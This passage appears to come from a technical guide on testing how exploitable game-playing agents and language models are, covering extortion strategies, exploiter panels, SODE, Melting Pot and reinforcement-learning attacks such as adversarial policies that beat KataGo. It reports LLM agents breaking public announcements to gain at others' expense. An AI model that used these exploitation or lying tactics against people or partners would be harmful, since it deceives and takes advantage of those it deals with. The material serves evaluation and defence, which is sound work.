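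DiGiovanni and Tewari use the egalitarian bargaining solution to decide what counts as unfair. Among the outcomes that give both players at least their security level, it picks the one that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over that level. Under this solution, a shared coin flip decides which player insists in Chicken, and each averages 0.625. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate and each gets 3 a round.

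An opponent's strategy is exploitative if even the best reply to it leaves the agent more than a set margin below its fair payoff. An agent is non-exploitable if no exploitative strategy earns the opponent more than the opponent's fair payoff in the long run. An agent that always cooperates is exploitable, because an opponent that always defects gets 5 a round instead of 3.

DiGiovanni and Tewari's formal definition is narrower and applies only to opponents that would also earn more than their fair payoff against the agent's safest strategy. In Chicken, the safest strategy is to yield, which gives an opponent that insists a payoff of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the safest strategy is to defect, which never gives the opponent more than 1, so the formal condition is never met. The guarantee matters for games like Chicken, where an opponent can gain by insisting when the agent plays safe.

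### How LAFF punishes exploitation

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), switches between four sub-strategies. One learns a best reply to the opponent, and the bully demands the best terms it can enforce for itself. The fair leader offers the egalitarian solution, and the safe strategy guarantees the security level. LAFF starts with the sub-strategy that could earn the most and moves on when its average payoff falls too far below that sub-strategy's target. It tolerates a smaller shortfall as evidence builds up.

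While learning a best reply, LAFF regularly checks whether its average payoff has reached the fair value, allowing for learning errors. If it has not, LAFF treats this as evidence of exploitation and switches to the fair leader. The safe strategy includes a similar check on whether the opponent is earning more than its fair payoff. The fair leader plays its own part of the fair outcome and, where necessary, punishes departures by holding the opponent to its security level for just long enough to make departing unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points and each round of punishment takes away at least 2. LAFF therefore needs two rounds, because one might only cancel the gain.

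In Chicken, LAFF needs no extra punishment to deter an opponent that always insists. LAFF keeps following the coin flip, so the opponent gets 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest. The opponent's average of 0.5 is below the 0.625 it could have had by taking turns. LAFF itself averages 0.125, half its security level. It would therefore score worse on exploitation loss than the learner that gives in, even though only LAFF makes bullying unprofitable.

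DiGiovanni and Tewari's tournament, which covered 11 games with 50 trials each, shows the same reversal. They report results separately for the two sides of each game, since some games are asymmetric:

| Agent facing the algorithm Bully | Agent's payoff (as player 1, as player 2) | Bully's payoff in the same matches |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard learner | 0.68, 0.63 | 0.85, 0.91 |
| LAFF | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.61, 0.61 |

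Q-learning kept more for itself, but LAFF gave Bully much less. Someone who expected to face LAFF would have done better by choosing LAFF too, since two copies of it earned 0.77 and 0.74. Exploitation loss alone doesn't show this, which is a good reason to report the exploiter's payoff as well.

However, LAFF is not especially cooperative. It earned 0.90 and 0.84 against Q-learning, which earned 0.66 and 0.71, because LAFF is designed to take the best terms it can get from opponents that follow unconditionally. An agent can be non-exploitable and still exploit others, so this definition does not replace the cooperative result.

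### What the regret guarantee covers

DiGiovanni and Tewari also prove a limit on LAFF's regret, which is a benchmark payoff multiplied by the number of rounds, minus what LAFF earned. The benchmark depends on the opponent:

| Opponent | Benchmark payoff per round | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on recent rounds | What the best reply earns | The best reply earns at least the fair payoff |
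| Learner that adapts to LAFF and insists on a fair share | The fair payoff | None beyond the description |
| Learner that adapts to LAFF and accepts any terms | The most LAFF can enforce for itself | None beyond the description |
| Any other opponent | The security level | It earns less than its fair payoff, by a margin, against LAFF's safe strategy |

With high probability, total regret grows no faster than roughly the number of rounds to the power 2/3. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and making a match eight times as long halves the bound on that average. No such bound can hold against exploiters, because LAFF gives up some of its own payoff to punish them.

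The guarantee also needs long matches. After 200,000 rounds in the experiments, LAFF's regret was still growing steadily in three of the games against a learner and a fixed rule that it should have handled well. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the settings for the switching tests were hard to choose and that longer matches might be necessary. The language models in the studies above mostly played ten to a hundred rounds, so the incentive-based definition is more useful to their testers than the theorem.

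Restricting the guarantee to certain kinds of opponent is hard to avoid. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) argues that an agent cannot reliably learn to cooperate without strong assumptions about how its partners learn. DiGiovanni and Tewari mention a simpler obstacle. An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma may always cooperate, or it may cooperate only until someone defects. The best reply is to defect against the first kind and cooperate with the second, but the agent cannot tell them apart without defecting, after which the second may never cooperate again.

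A tester who uses regret in place of exploitation loss should check which version a study reports. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that the classical version treats the opponent's moves as fixed. An agent that always defects has no regret of this kind against tit-for-tat, because defecting was the best reply to every move tit-for-tat made. If the agent had cooperated in every round, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 30 points over ten rounds instead of 14.

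### Comparing results across games

Results from different games need a common scale. The usual formula sets mutual defection to 0 and mutual cooperation to 1:

scaled payoff = (payoff − mutual defection) / (mutual cooperation − mutual defection)

The endpoints then match, but payoffs outside them may not. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates while its partner defects scores −0.5 for the round. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Tewolde and colleagues use, the same agent scores −1. An agent that behaves identically in both games would therefore seem twice as exploitable in the second.

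Scaling is harder when people disagree about what cooperation means. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a game where two players choose between two concerts and get nothing if they choose differently. One concert gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The first has the higher total and the second is more equal. The researchers therefore score an outcome by whichever accepted standard of welfare, w, suits it best:

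score = the largest value, over the accepted standards, of [w(outcome) − w(disagreement)] / [best possible w − w(disagreement)]

If the accepted standards are the total payoff and the smaller of the two payoffs, meeting at either concert scores 1 and failing to meet scores 0. Researchers still have to choose the disagreement point for each game. Stastny and colleagues use mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but in one of their coin-collecting games they use the outcome where the players block each other from every coin.

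They also found that agents willing to accept several standards cooperated more often, but a stubborn partner could take advantage of this. An agent that would accept either concert ends up at the one its partner insists on. It then gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had at its preferred concert, though 2 is still more than it would get with no agreement. A tester can only say whether this is exploitation after choosing a reference payoff.

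Before deciding how to weight the two results, a report should declare at least:

- the game's payoffs, the match length and whether the players know when the match ends
- the cooperative partners, and what they do when the agent takes advantage of them
- the agent's and the partner's payoffs in those matches, as separate figures
- whether each exploiter maximises its own profit or the agent's loss
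- the reference payoff for the exploitation loss and the baseline for the exploiter's gain
- whether the figures are averages or worst cases, and how many matches they come from
- the payoffs that correspond to 0 and 1 on any common scale

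## Building a panel of exploiters

An exploiter panel is a fixed, published set of exploiters that every target agent faces. The main reason to use rule-based opponents, as Affonso explains, is that each follows the same rule for every model, so differences in the results come from the models. A panel also needs cooperative partners as controls, because an agent that distrusts everyone would pass a test with only exploiters.

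### Kinds of exploiter

A panel is easiest to interpret when each exploiter targets one weakness:

| Exploiter | What it does | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | Defects in every round | Cooperating with a partner that never does |
| Turncoat | Plays tit-for-tat for part of the match, then defects | Relying too long on a good record |
| Last-round defector | Plays tit-for-tat, then defects at the end | Forgetting that the match is about to end |
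| Prober | Defects now and then | Tolerating small, repeated losses |
| Extortioner | Cooperates just enough to make cooperation pay | Accepting an unfair split |
| False announcer | Promises one move and makes another | Believing words over conduct |
| Coalition | Several players work against one | Watching only one partner at a time |

The Welfare Diplomacy exploiter was a turncoat, since it disarmed before it attacked. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested the same weakness in the prisoner's dilemma by replacing the opponent's strategy partway through the match. Their main tournament used 240 classic strategies, but a large set is not automatically a good panel, because many classic strategies are cooperative and an average over all 240 mixes friendly and hostile partners.

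The first four exploiters in the table are simple to program. Extortion takes some mathematics, and the last two need a game with messages or more than two players.

### Extortion

An extortioner does not have to defect in every round. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player can force a fixed, unequal relation between the players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. The strategy needs to remember only the previous round, and a longer memory gives the other player no advantage.

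Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. A standard formula gives the players' average scores as ratios of determinants, which are numbers calculated from a table of these probabilities and the payoffs. Press and Dyson found probabilities that make one of the determinants zero regardless of the other player's strategy, and this is what fixes the relation between the scores. They therefore call these strategies zero-determinant strategies. For an extortioner with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the relation is:

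extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does. Press and Dyson give this example:

| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortioner cooperated, partner defected | 1/2 |
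| Extortioner defected, partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, only the first and third rows matter. If c is the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates, then in the long run:

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11

The extortioner earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The cooperator earns 3 and 0, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Both averages match the paper's. The extortioner gains 2.73 over 1 and the cooperator gains 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

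The cooperator cannot improve on 1.91 by defecting, because any reply that lowers the extortioner's score also lowers the cooperator's own. Full cooperation is therefore the best response. As χ grows, however, the extortioner's best possible average approaches 13/3 and the partner's approaches 1, which leaves the partner almost no reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, with χ = 1.

This creates a problem for scoring. The table below gives expected totals over 30 rounds against another extortioner with a factor of 3, which defects first and whose four probabilities are 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0:

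| Target agent | Agent earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 55.0 | 113.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Always defect | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Always cooperate has the smallest exploitation loss here, whichever reference payoff the tester uses. But it gives the extortioner 23 points more than the 90 from mutual cooperation, while tit-for-tat keeps the extortioner more than 52 points below 90. A tester should therefore measure exploitation by an extortioner by how much the extortioner gains. Tit-for-tat is robust by this measure, and Young (2017) also found in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* that it is an efficient defence against extortion when the players move in turn.

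People tend to resist extortion even when resisting costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. The generous programs were designed to encourage cooperation but not to earn more than their partner. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and 67.7% with generous programs. When a student cooperated 10% less with the stronger extortioner, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. The extortioners earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs.

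### Lies, pressure and groups

An exploiter can also use shared announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents privately plan a move, announce one publicly and then choose. In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if nobody does, but each player always does better individually by ordering the expensive one.

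| Group | Llama 4 Maverick's payoff | Other agents' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | 2.99 | – |
| One Llama and four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama and four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |

In the mixed groups, the Llama agent ordered cheap meals when the others announced cheap meals, and the others then ordered expensive ones. It did worse when it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements. In self-play, Llama would have ranked above GPT-5.2, whose agents earned exactly 2.00.

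Counting broken promises would not have revealed this, because the rates were similar. The all-Llama groups broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one, which hurt nobody, and GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% in its own groups. A false announcer in a panel should therefore gain from its lies, and the tester should record the payoffs. Scripting the announcer would also make results easier to compare, since Shi and colleagues' partners were ordinary models that chose their own moves. The payoff gaps were much smaller in the other five games.

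Exploiters can also apply pressure without lying. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests buyers against a seller that begs for a higher price, one that insults and threatens the buyer, and one that refuses nearly every offer. A Qwen model trained to negotiate earned rewards of 0.695 against the begging seller and 0.499 against the insulting one, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.380 and 0.126. To measure the effect of the pressure, a tester should also run the same seller without the begging or insults, because a low reward may only mean the buyer bargains badly.

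In a group, an exploiter can target one member. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) compares an adversary that disrupts the negotiation generally with one that targets a specific party, the Local Labour Union. The union did worse when it was the target. The tester should report each party's payoff, since such a loss could be missed in a group average.

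Group averages also mix the exploiters' behaviour with that of their victims. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) adds persistent defectors to groups playing five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperation rate with GPT-5.5 fell from 0.954 to 0.830. That rate covers all agents, so at least part of the fall comes from the defectors' own moves. The rate doesn't measure how well the other agents protected themselves.

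### Control partners

The controls should include partners that an overly suspicious agent would mistake for exploiters. Tit-for-tat is the basic conditional cooperator, and any agent that cooperates steadily does well with it. A partner that sometimes defects by mistake is more demanding. Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake in round 4 of ten. They then take turns defecting until the end, as tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat do. The player who made no mistake finishes with 24 points, but would have finished with 27 if it had overlooked the mistake.

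*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* makes the same point about populations of players. Under noise, a generous version of tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, is more stable than the strict version because forgiveness stops retaliation from spreading.

An incompetent partner is harder to classify. Against an agent that always cooperates, a partner that chooses by coin flip earns an average of 40 points over ten rounds and leaves the agent with an average of 15. A prober that defects in every even round produces the same two figures. Because these payoffs are the same, the tester has to decide beforehand which partner counts as an exploiter and keep their results separate. The agent's best reply to the coin-flipper is to defect every time, so the tester should also check the coin-flipper's payoff to see whether the agent took advantage of it.

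A negotiation panel needs controls who are stubborn but still want a deal. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) puts five parties through a series of negotiations. One secretly wants no agreement and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Some of the others can be hard bargainers, who want a deal but hold out for better terms. An agent that treats every refusal as sabotage would wrongly distrust the hard bargainers.

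A deal needs four of the five votes, so the saboteur cannot block one alone. Two saboteurs voting together could block every deal the honest parties propose, so adding a second would be a simple test for coalitions. The agents identified the single saboteur within a few games, but this raised the agreement rate significantly only when their instructions explained how to use the information.

Sometimes a high agreement rate also came with many bad deals. In the baseline runs, GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5% of games, compared with 47% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-5.4-Mini's rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than it would have had without a deal, was 67.8%, and Gemini's was zero.

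### Melting Pot

Google DeepMind's Melting Pot combined exploiters and controls in one test before language models became common test subjects. It was built for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 game worlds, called substrates, and over 250 test scenarios. Each scenario places the agents being evaluated, called the focal population, in a substrate with a background population of ready-made partners.

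Developers can train their agents in a Melting Pot substrate as much as they like, but never with the background population. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the first version of Melting Pot, also rules out learning during the test. A high score therefore means that the agents coped with partners they had never met.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, which tests whether a few exploiters can ruin a cooperative group. One scenario puts six focal agents in a prisoner's dilemma with two background agents that always defect, to see whether the six can keep cooperating with each other. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, which tests whether one agent can recognise and fit in with the habits of a group it has joined. For example, a single focal agent might join seven partners who cooperate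 until someone defects on them and then defect for the rest of the match.

The two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma has ten scenarios. Their partners include a cooperator, a defector, a turncoat, tit-for-tat with and without mistakes, and partners that defect forever after the agent defects once or twice. Two other partners defect at first but switch to a form of tit-for-tat if the agent punishes them. An agent does well with these two only if it retaliates and then forgives. The researchers built partners with such rules by training networks to carry out simple behaviours and using short scripts to switch between them.

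Melting Pot's main score is the average payoff of the focal agents, which they can raise by exploiting their partners. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the background population's payoff as a secondary measure, which would show whether the focal agents did well at their partners' expense. The published scores are also averages over all scenarios in a substrate. Agents trained on the group's total reward did best in the prisoner's dilemma worlds, but the average doesn't show whether they gained more from friendly partners or lost less to hostile ones.

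### Calibrating the panel

Before testing any language model, the tester should run every partner against simple agents whose weaknesses are known. Piche and colleagues, for example, used always cooperate, always defect and a model prompted to play tit-for-tat as reference agents. The table below adds two more. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, and grim defects forever after the first one. The figures are the agent's points over ten rounds:

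| Partner | Always cooperate | Tit-for-two-tats | Tit-for-tat | Grim | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 0 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Turncoat (defects from round 6) | 15 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| Last-round defector | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 14 |
| Prober (defects in even rounds) | 15 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| *Average over exploiters* | 14.25 | 17 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 17 |
| Control: tit-for-tat with a mistake in round 4 | 27 | 27 | 24 | 19 | 14 |

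The constant defector separates always cooperate from the rest but barely distinguishes the others. The prober distinguishes them better, because tit-for-two-tats never faces two defections in a row and so does no better than always cooperate. The last-round defector takes the same amount from every agent that cooperates until someone defects. It can show only whether an agent anticipates the end of the match, and an agent can save at most 1 point by also defecting in the last round.

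Grim has the best average against the exploiters but scores 5 points less than tit-for-tat on the control row, because it never forgives the mistake. Without the control row, the least forgiving agent that still cooperates at first would score best on the panel.

Calibration also reveals scales that don't work. Melting Pot sets 0 and 1 for each scenario using the scores of the worst and best agents. These are usually an agent that acts at random and one trained directly on the test scenario, which Agapiou and colleagues call an "exploiter" even though it may have no one to exploit. In several scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent scored so badly that all the trained agents appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of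 its partners' way.

Language models add another source of error because changing the prompt can change the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* keeps four opponents fixed and varies the model's persona, the description of the game and the format of its memory, with 30 simulations for each version. Testing a panel in the same way would show whether an apparent weakness comes from the model or from one wording of the prompt.

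### Held-out exploiters, hidden identities and match length

A published panel is easy to reproduce, but developers can also train on it. Suppose an agent has learned that the turncoat in the table switches after round 5, so the agent cooperates for four rounds and then defects. It earns 22 points, 3 more than tit-for-tat. If the turncoat switches after round 7 instead, the agent still earns 22, but tit-for-tat earns 23. The tester can publish the types of exploiter but hide some settings, such as the switching round, the frequency of probing and the extortion factor. Changing the hidden settings from time to time would limit what developers can learn from repeated submissions.

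The agent should not know which kind of partner it is facing. Hilbe and colleagues did not tell their participants that they were playing a computer or how long the game would last. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking of strategies in longer games where people knew that their opponent was a computer. Once these people had learned how to play, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortioners ended up earning more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. People may see less point in punishing a program that cannot take offence or change its mind. But the games also differed in length, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of knowing about the computer.

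Match length matters because agents need time to recognise subtle exploitation. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, participants cooperated more with generous programs than with extortionate ones, by 22.7 percentage points in the first ten rounds and 36.3 in the last ten. A ten-round test would have missed much of that later difference. An extortioner with a factor of 1.5 defects on an unconditional cooperator in only about 15% of rounds in the long run, so over ten rounds it could easily be mistaken for a cooperator that makes occasional errors.

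Whether to tell the agent the game's length is a separate choice. Affonso tells the agent that there will be ten rounds and which round it is in, which makes last-round defection a fair test of planning. In tests for extortion or probing, ending the game at a random round keeps last-round effects out of the results.

### Weighting the results

An equally weighted average depends on how many versions of each exploiter the panel contains. In the ten-round table, always defect and tit-for-two-tats tie at 17 points. If the tester adds three more exploiters that behave just like the constant defector, always defect leads 14 to 13.1, even though neither agent has changed. Averaging within each type of exploiter first, and then across types, prevents this. The tester should also publish the result for every exploiter so others can apply different weights.

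Weights can instead reflect how often an agent will probably meet each type of exploiter, if data are available. A worst-case score needs no weights, but it reflects only the most damaging exploiter.

Tewolde and colleagues use two weightings to score language models playing each other. The first is an equal average over all pairings. The second scores each model against the final mix of a simulated population in which successful models become more common. The second weighting is useful for studying which agents would last in a competitive market. It is less suitable for a panel, because an exploiter that most agents resist would disappear from the population, and the score would no longer count the few agents still vulnerable to it.

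### SODE

*SODE* (short for Social Dynamics Evaluation) applies a small panel of extortionate and generous partners to language models. The four partners come from the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. Each cooperates with these probabilities:

| Partner | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner cooperated | After only the model cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
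| Strong extortion | 0 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 |
| Mild extortion | 0 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 |
| Mild generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 |

Strong extortion is the strategy from the 30-round example above. The generous partners always cooperate with a model that always cooperates, so the model and its partner each earn 3 a round. If the model always defects, strong generosity still cooperates in 4 of every 13 rounds on average, so the model earns 2.23 a round and the partner earns 0.69.

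Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against every partner. The prompt stated the exact length and told the model to maximise its total score. *SODE* then measures how differently a model treats the two kinds of partner:

Regime discrimination = cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with extortionate partners

It also reports the conditional cooperation drop, which is how much less a model cooperates after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

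| Agent | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| *For comparison:* tit-for-tat | 0.89 | 1 |
| *For comparison:* always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
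| *For comparison:* people, in Hilbe and colleagues | 0.34 | – |

The figures for tit-for-tat and always cooperate follow from the partners' probabilities. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. *SODE* describes the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and easy to exploit. Its split between reasoning and instruction-tuned models is less convincing, because Olmo, a reasoning model, reacted even less to the type of partner than Gemma did. All five are small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

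The researchers also tried reminding models that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it cooperated more steadily with generous partners. There was little sign that it defended itself better against extortioners, since its cooperation with them collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. Llama's score barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10.

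### What cooperation rates miss

The difference between two rates hides the rates themselves. An agent that always defects also has a regime discrimination of 0, the same as always cooperate. Two agents that choose at random, with fixed probabilities, show what this means for payoffs. Both have a regime discrimination of 0.5, and the figures are long-run averages per round against the strong versions of the partners:

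| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with generous partner | 100% | 50% |
| Cooperation with extortioner | 50% | 0% |
| Agent's payoff with generous partner | 3.00 | 2.69 |
| Generous partner's payoff | 3.00 | 2.06 |
| Agent's payoff with extortioner | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| Extortioner's payoff | 2.56 | 1.00 |

Extortion is moderately profitable against agent A and worthless against agent B, but agent B also exploits generous partners. A user might reasonably choose either agent, and regime discrimination does not show this tradeoff.

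The instruction to maximise the total score makes low discrimination harder to interpret. Until the last few rounds, steady cooperation is the best reply to all four partners, including the extortioners. A model that cooperated with everyone for this reason would have a discrimination score close to 0, and so would a model that failed to detect the extortion. Qwen made the mistake of defecting. In its written reasoning, it estimated the partner's chance of cooperating and compared the expected payoffs for a single round, but didn't consider how the partner would respond later.

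*SODE* plots both players' payoffs. Under extortion, the reasoning models ended up near mutual defection, and the instruction-tuned models more often earned less than their partners. But in the long run, an extortioner with a factor above 1 earns more than any partner that averages more than 1 a round, so earning less than the extortioner is weak evidence of exploitability. The extortioner's payoff is more useful, and a table of that payoff for each model would make *SODE* a two-part report.

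### What a fixed panel cannot show

The largest loss an agent suffers against a panel is only a lower bound on the most it could lose to any exploiter. Imagine an agent that plays tit-for-tat with one flaw: if its partner defects twice and then cooperates twice, it cooperates for the rest of the match. None of the partners in the ten-round table makes those moves, so the agent's results there would be the same as tit-for-tat's. An exploiter that knew about the flaw could trigger it in four rounds and then defect for the rest of the match. Over 30 rounds, the exploiter would earn 139 points and the agent 9, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat never scores less than 29.

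Adding scripted partners would expose the flaw only if one happened to make the right four moves. A trigger is even harder to find in conversation, where it could be any phrase, argument or false claim. A poor result against a well-calibrated exploiter is good evidence of a weakness, but an agent that does well may still be exploitable by partners outside the panel. To find the flaw in this example, the tester would have to search for an exploiter of that particular agent.

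## Training exploiters with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can find the trigger in the flawed tit-for-tat agent described above, even if nobody suspects it exists. At the start of training, an exploiter that chooses at random makes the four necessary moves in a row in about 89% of 30-round matches. When it does so early enough in a match, high payoffs follow and training reinforces the moves.

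### From a frozen target to a budget curve

The tester first freezes the target agent so that its strategy stays the same. As Timbers and colleagues note, this turns a two-player game into a single-player problem, because the frozen player becomes part of the environment. The exploiter can then learn by trial and error with any standard algorithm. In very small games, calculating the exact best response is much faster than learning an approximation. For Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, the calculation took 30 microseconds, while the learning took 150 seconds.

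Next, the tester chooses the exploiter's reward. Rewarding the exploiter for its own payoff produces a profit-maximiser, and rewarding it for the target's loss produces a harm-maximiser. The reward can also combine the two, for example as the exploiter's payoff minus λ times the target's. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, the best exploiter cooperates until the last round for any λ below 1 and always defects for any λ above 1. Because a small change in the reward can produce a very different exploiter, a report should give the exact formula.

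After training, the tester freezes the exploiter too and scores it in fresh matches. Scores from the matches used to choose a strategy are too high because they include luck. In ten fair coin flips, for example, the more common side comes up about 62% of the time on average, but betting on that side wins only 50% of new flips. Foster (2026) avoids this problem in *Do Language Models Mix?*, a study of matching pennies, a game where one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. He used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's best move and the other half to score it. Even when the six models could use a random number generator, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of them. Its gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, was indistinguishable from zero.

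The tester repeats the evaluation at intervals during training and plots the exploiter's gain against the number of matches or computing time used so far. Calculating the gain also requires a cooperative partner's payoff against the same target. The curve distinguishes agents that have the same worst-case exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess player that always resigns with a strong one that loses to a single clever line of play. Both are maximally exploitable, but the strong player's weakness is much harder to find.

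A tester can also use the same method against different targets and compare the results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of an AI player of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The exploiters earned about 1.0 a round against a version trained for 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against later ones.

### Exploiting strong Go programs

Some of the best evidence for this method comes from the board game Go, which is zero-sum. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. The exploiter won by steering games towards final positions that AlphaZero misjudged under computer scoring rules. Human players would have counted those games as wins for AlphaZero.

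In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. An exploiter that starts from random play would lose almost every game against KataGo and learn little. They therefore trained the exploiter against older, weaker versions first, and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

The first exploiter beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer rules. Training took about 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped the trick completely.

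The researchers then trained another exploiter against the repaired program, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The exploiter lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best human players. Both exploiters lose to human amateurs, so ranking opponents by general skill would not have identified either as a threat.

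KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others:

| Defence | Losses to earlier exploiters | Losses to an exploiter trained against the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | None against the original exploiter | 91% at 512 positions per move |
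| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A few percent | 81% at 512 positions per move |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 positions per move | 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

Training these new exploiters against the first two defences took only about 5% or 6% of the computing used to train the program. A tester who reused the old exploiters would have found all three programs nearly secure, so each new version of a target needs its own search for exploiters. The defences still helped by increasing the computing needed for an attack. The exploiter that won 81% of games against the second program won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, and further training had stopped helping.

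### Why a failed search proves little

No exploiter can earn more than a best response, so a learned exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly, their learned exploiter recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of it. In a larger poker game, it earned only 69% of the possible winnings against a player that always calls, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge earned 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned exploiter earned 99% and the older method 65%. It is therefore worthwhile to run more than one kind of search.

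An exploiter can fail to find a winning strategy even when one exists. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat an early version of AlphaZero but not later ones. They believe it never won a game against the later versions, so training had no wins to reinforce. Winning strategies did exist, because the fully trained chess agent still lost to the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

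The alternating training in Go shows even more clearly that a poorly trained exploiter can make an agent look robust. The exploiters from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, but the exploiter from the final round beat every version. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier exploiters had got stuck during training.

Training settings also affect the results. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers of several sizes with reinforcement learning in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* The smallest model's score rose by only 0.001 at the learning rate they used for every size. A rate ten times higher improved its score, but mostly against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners. A tester who tried only the lower rate might have wrongly concluded that a model that small could not learn to negotiate.

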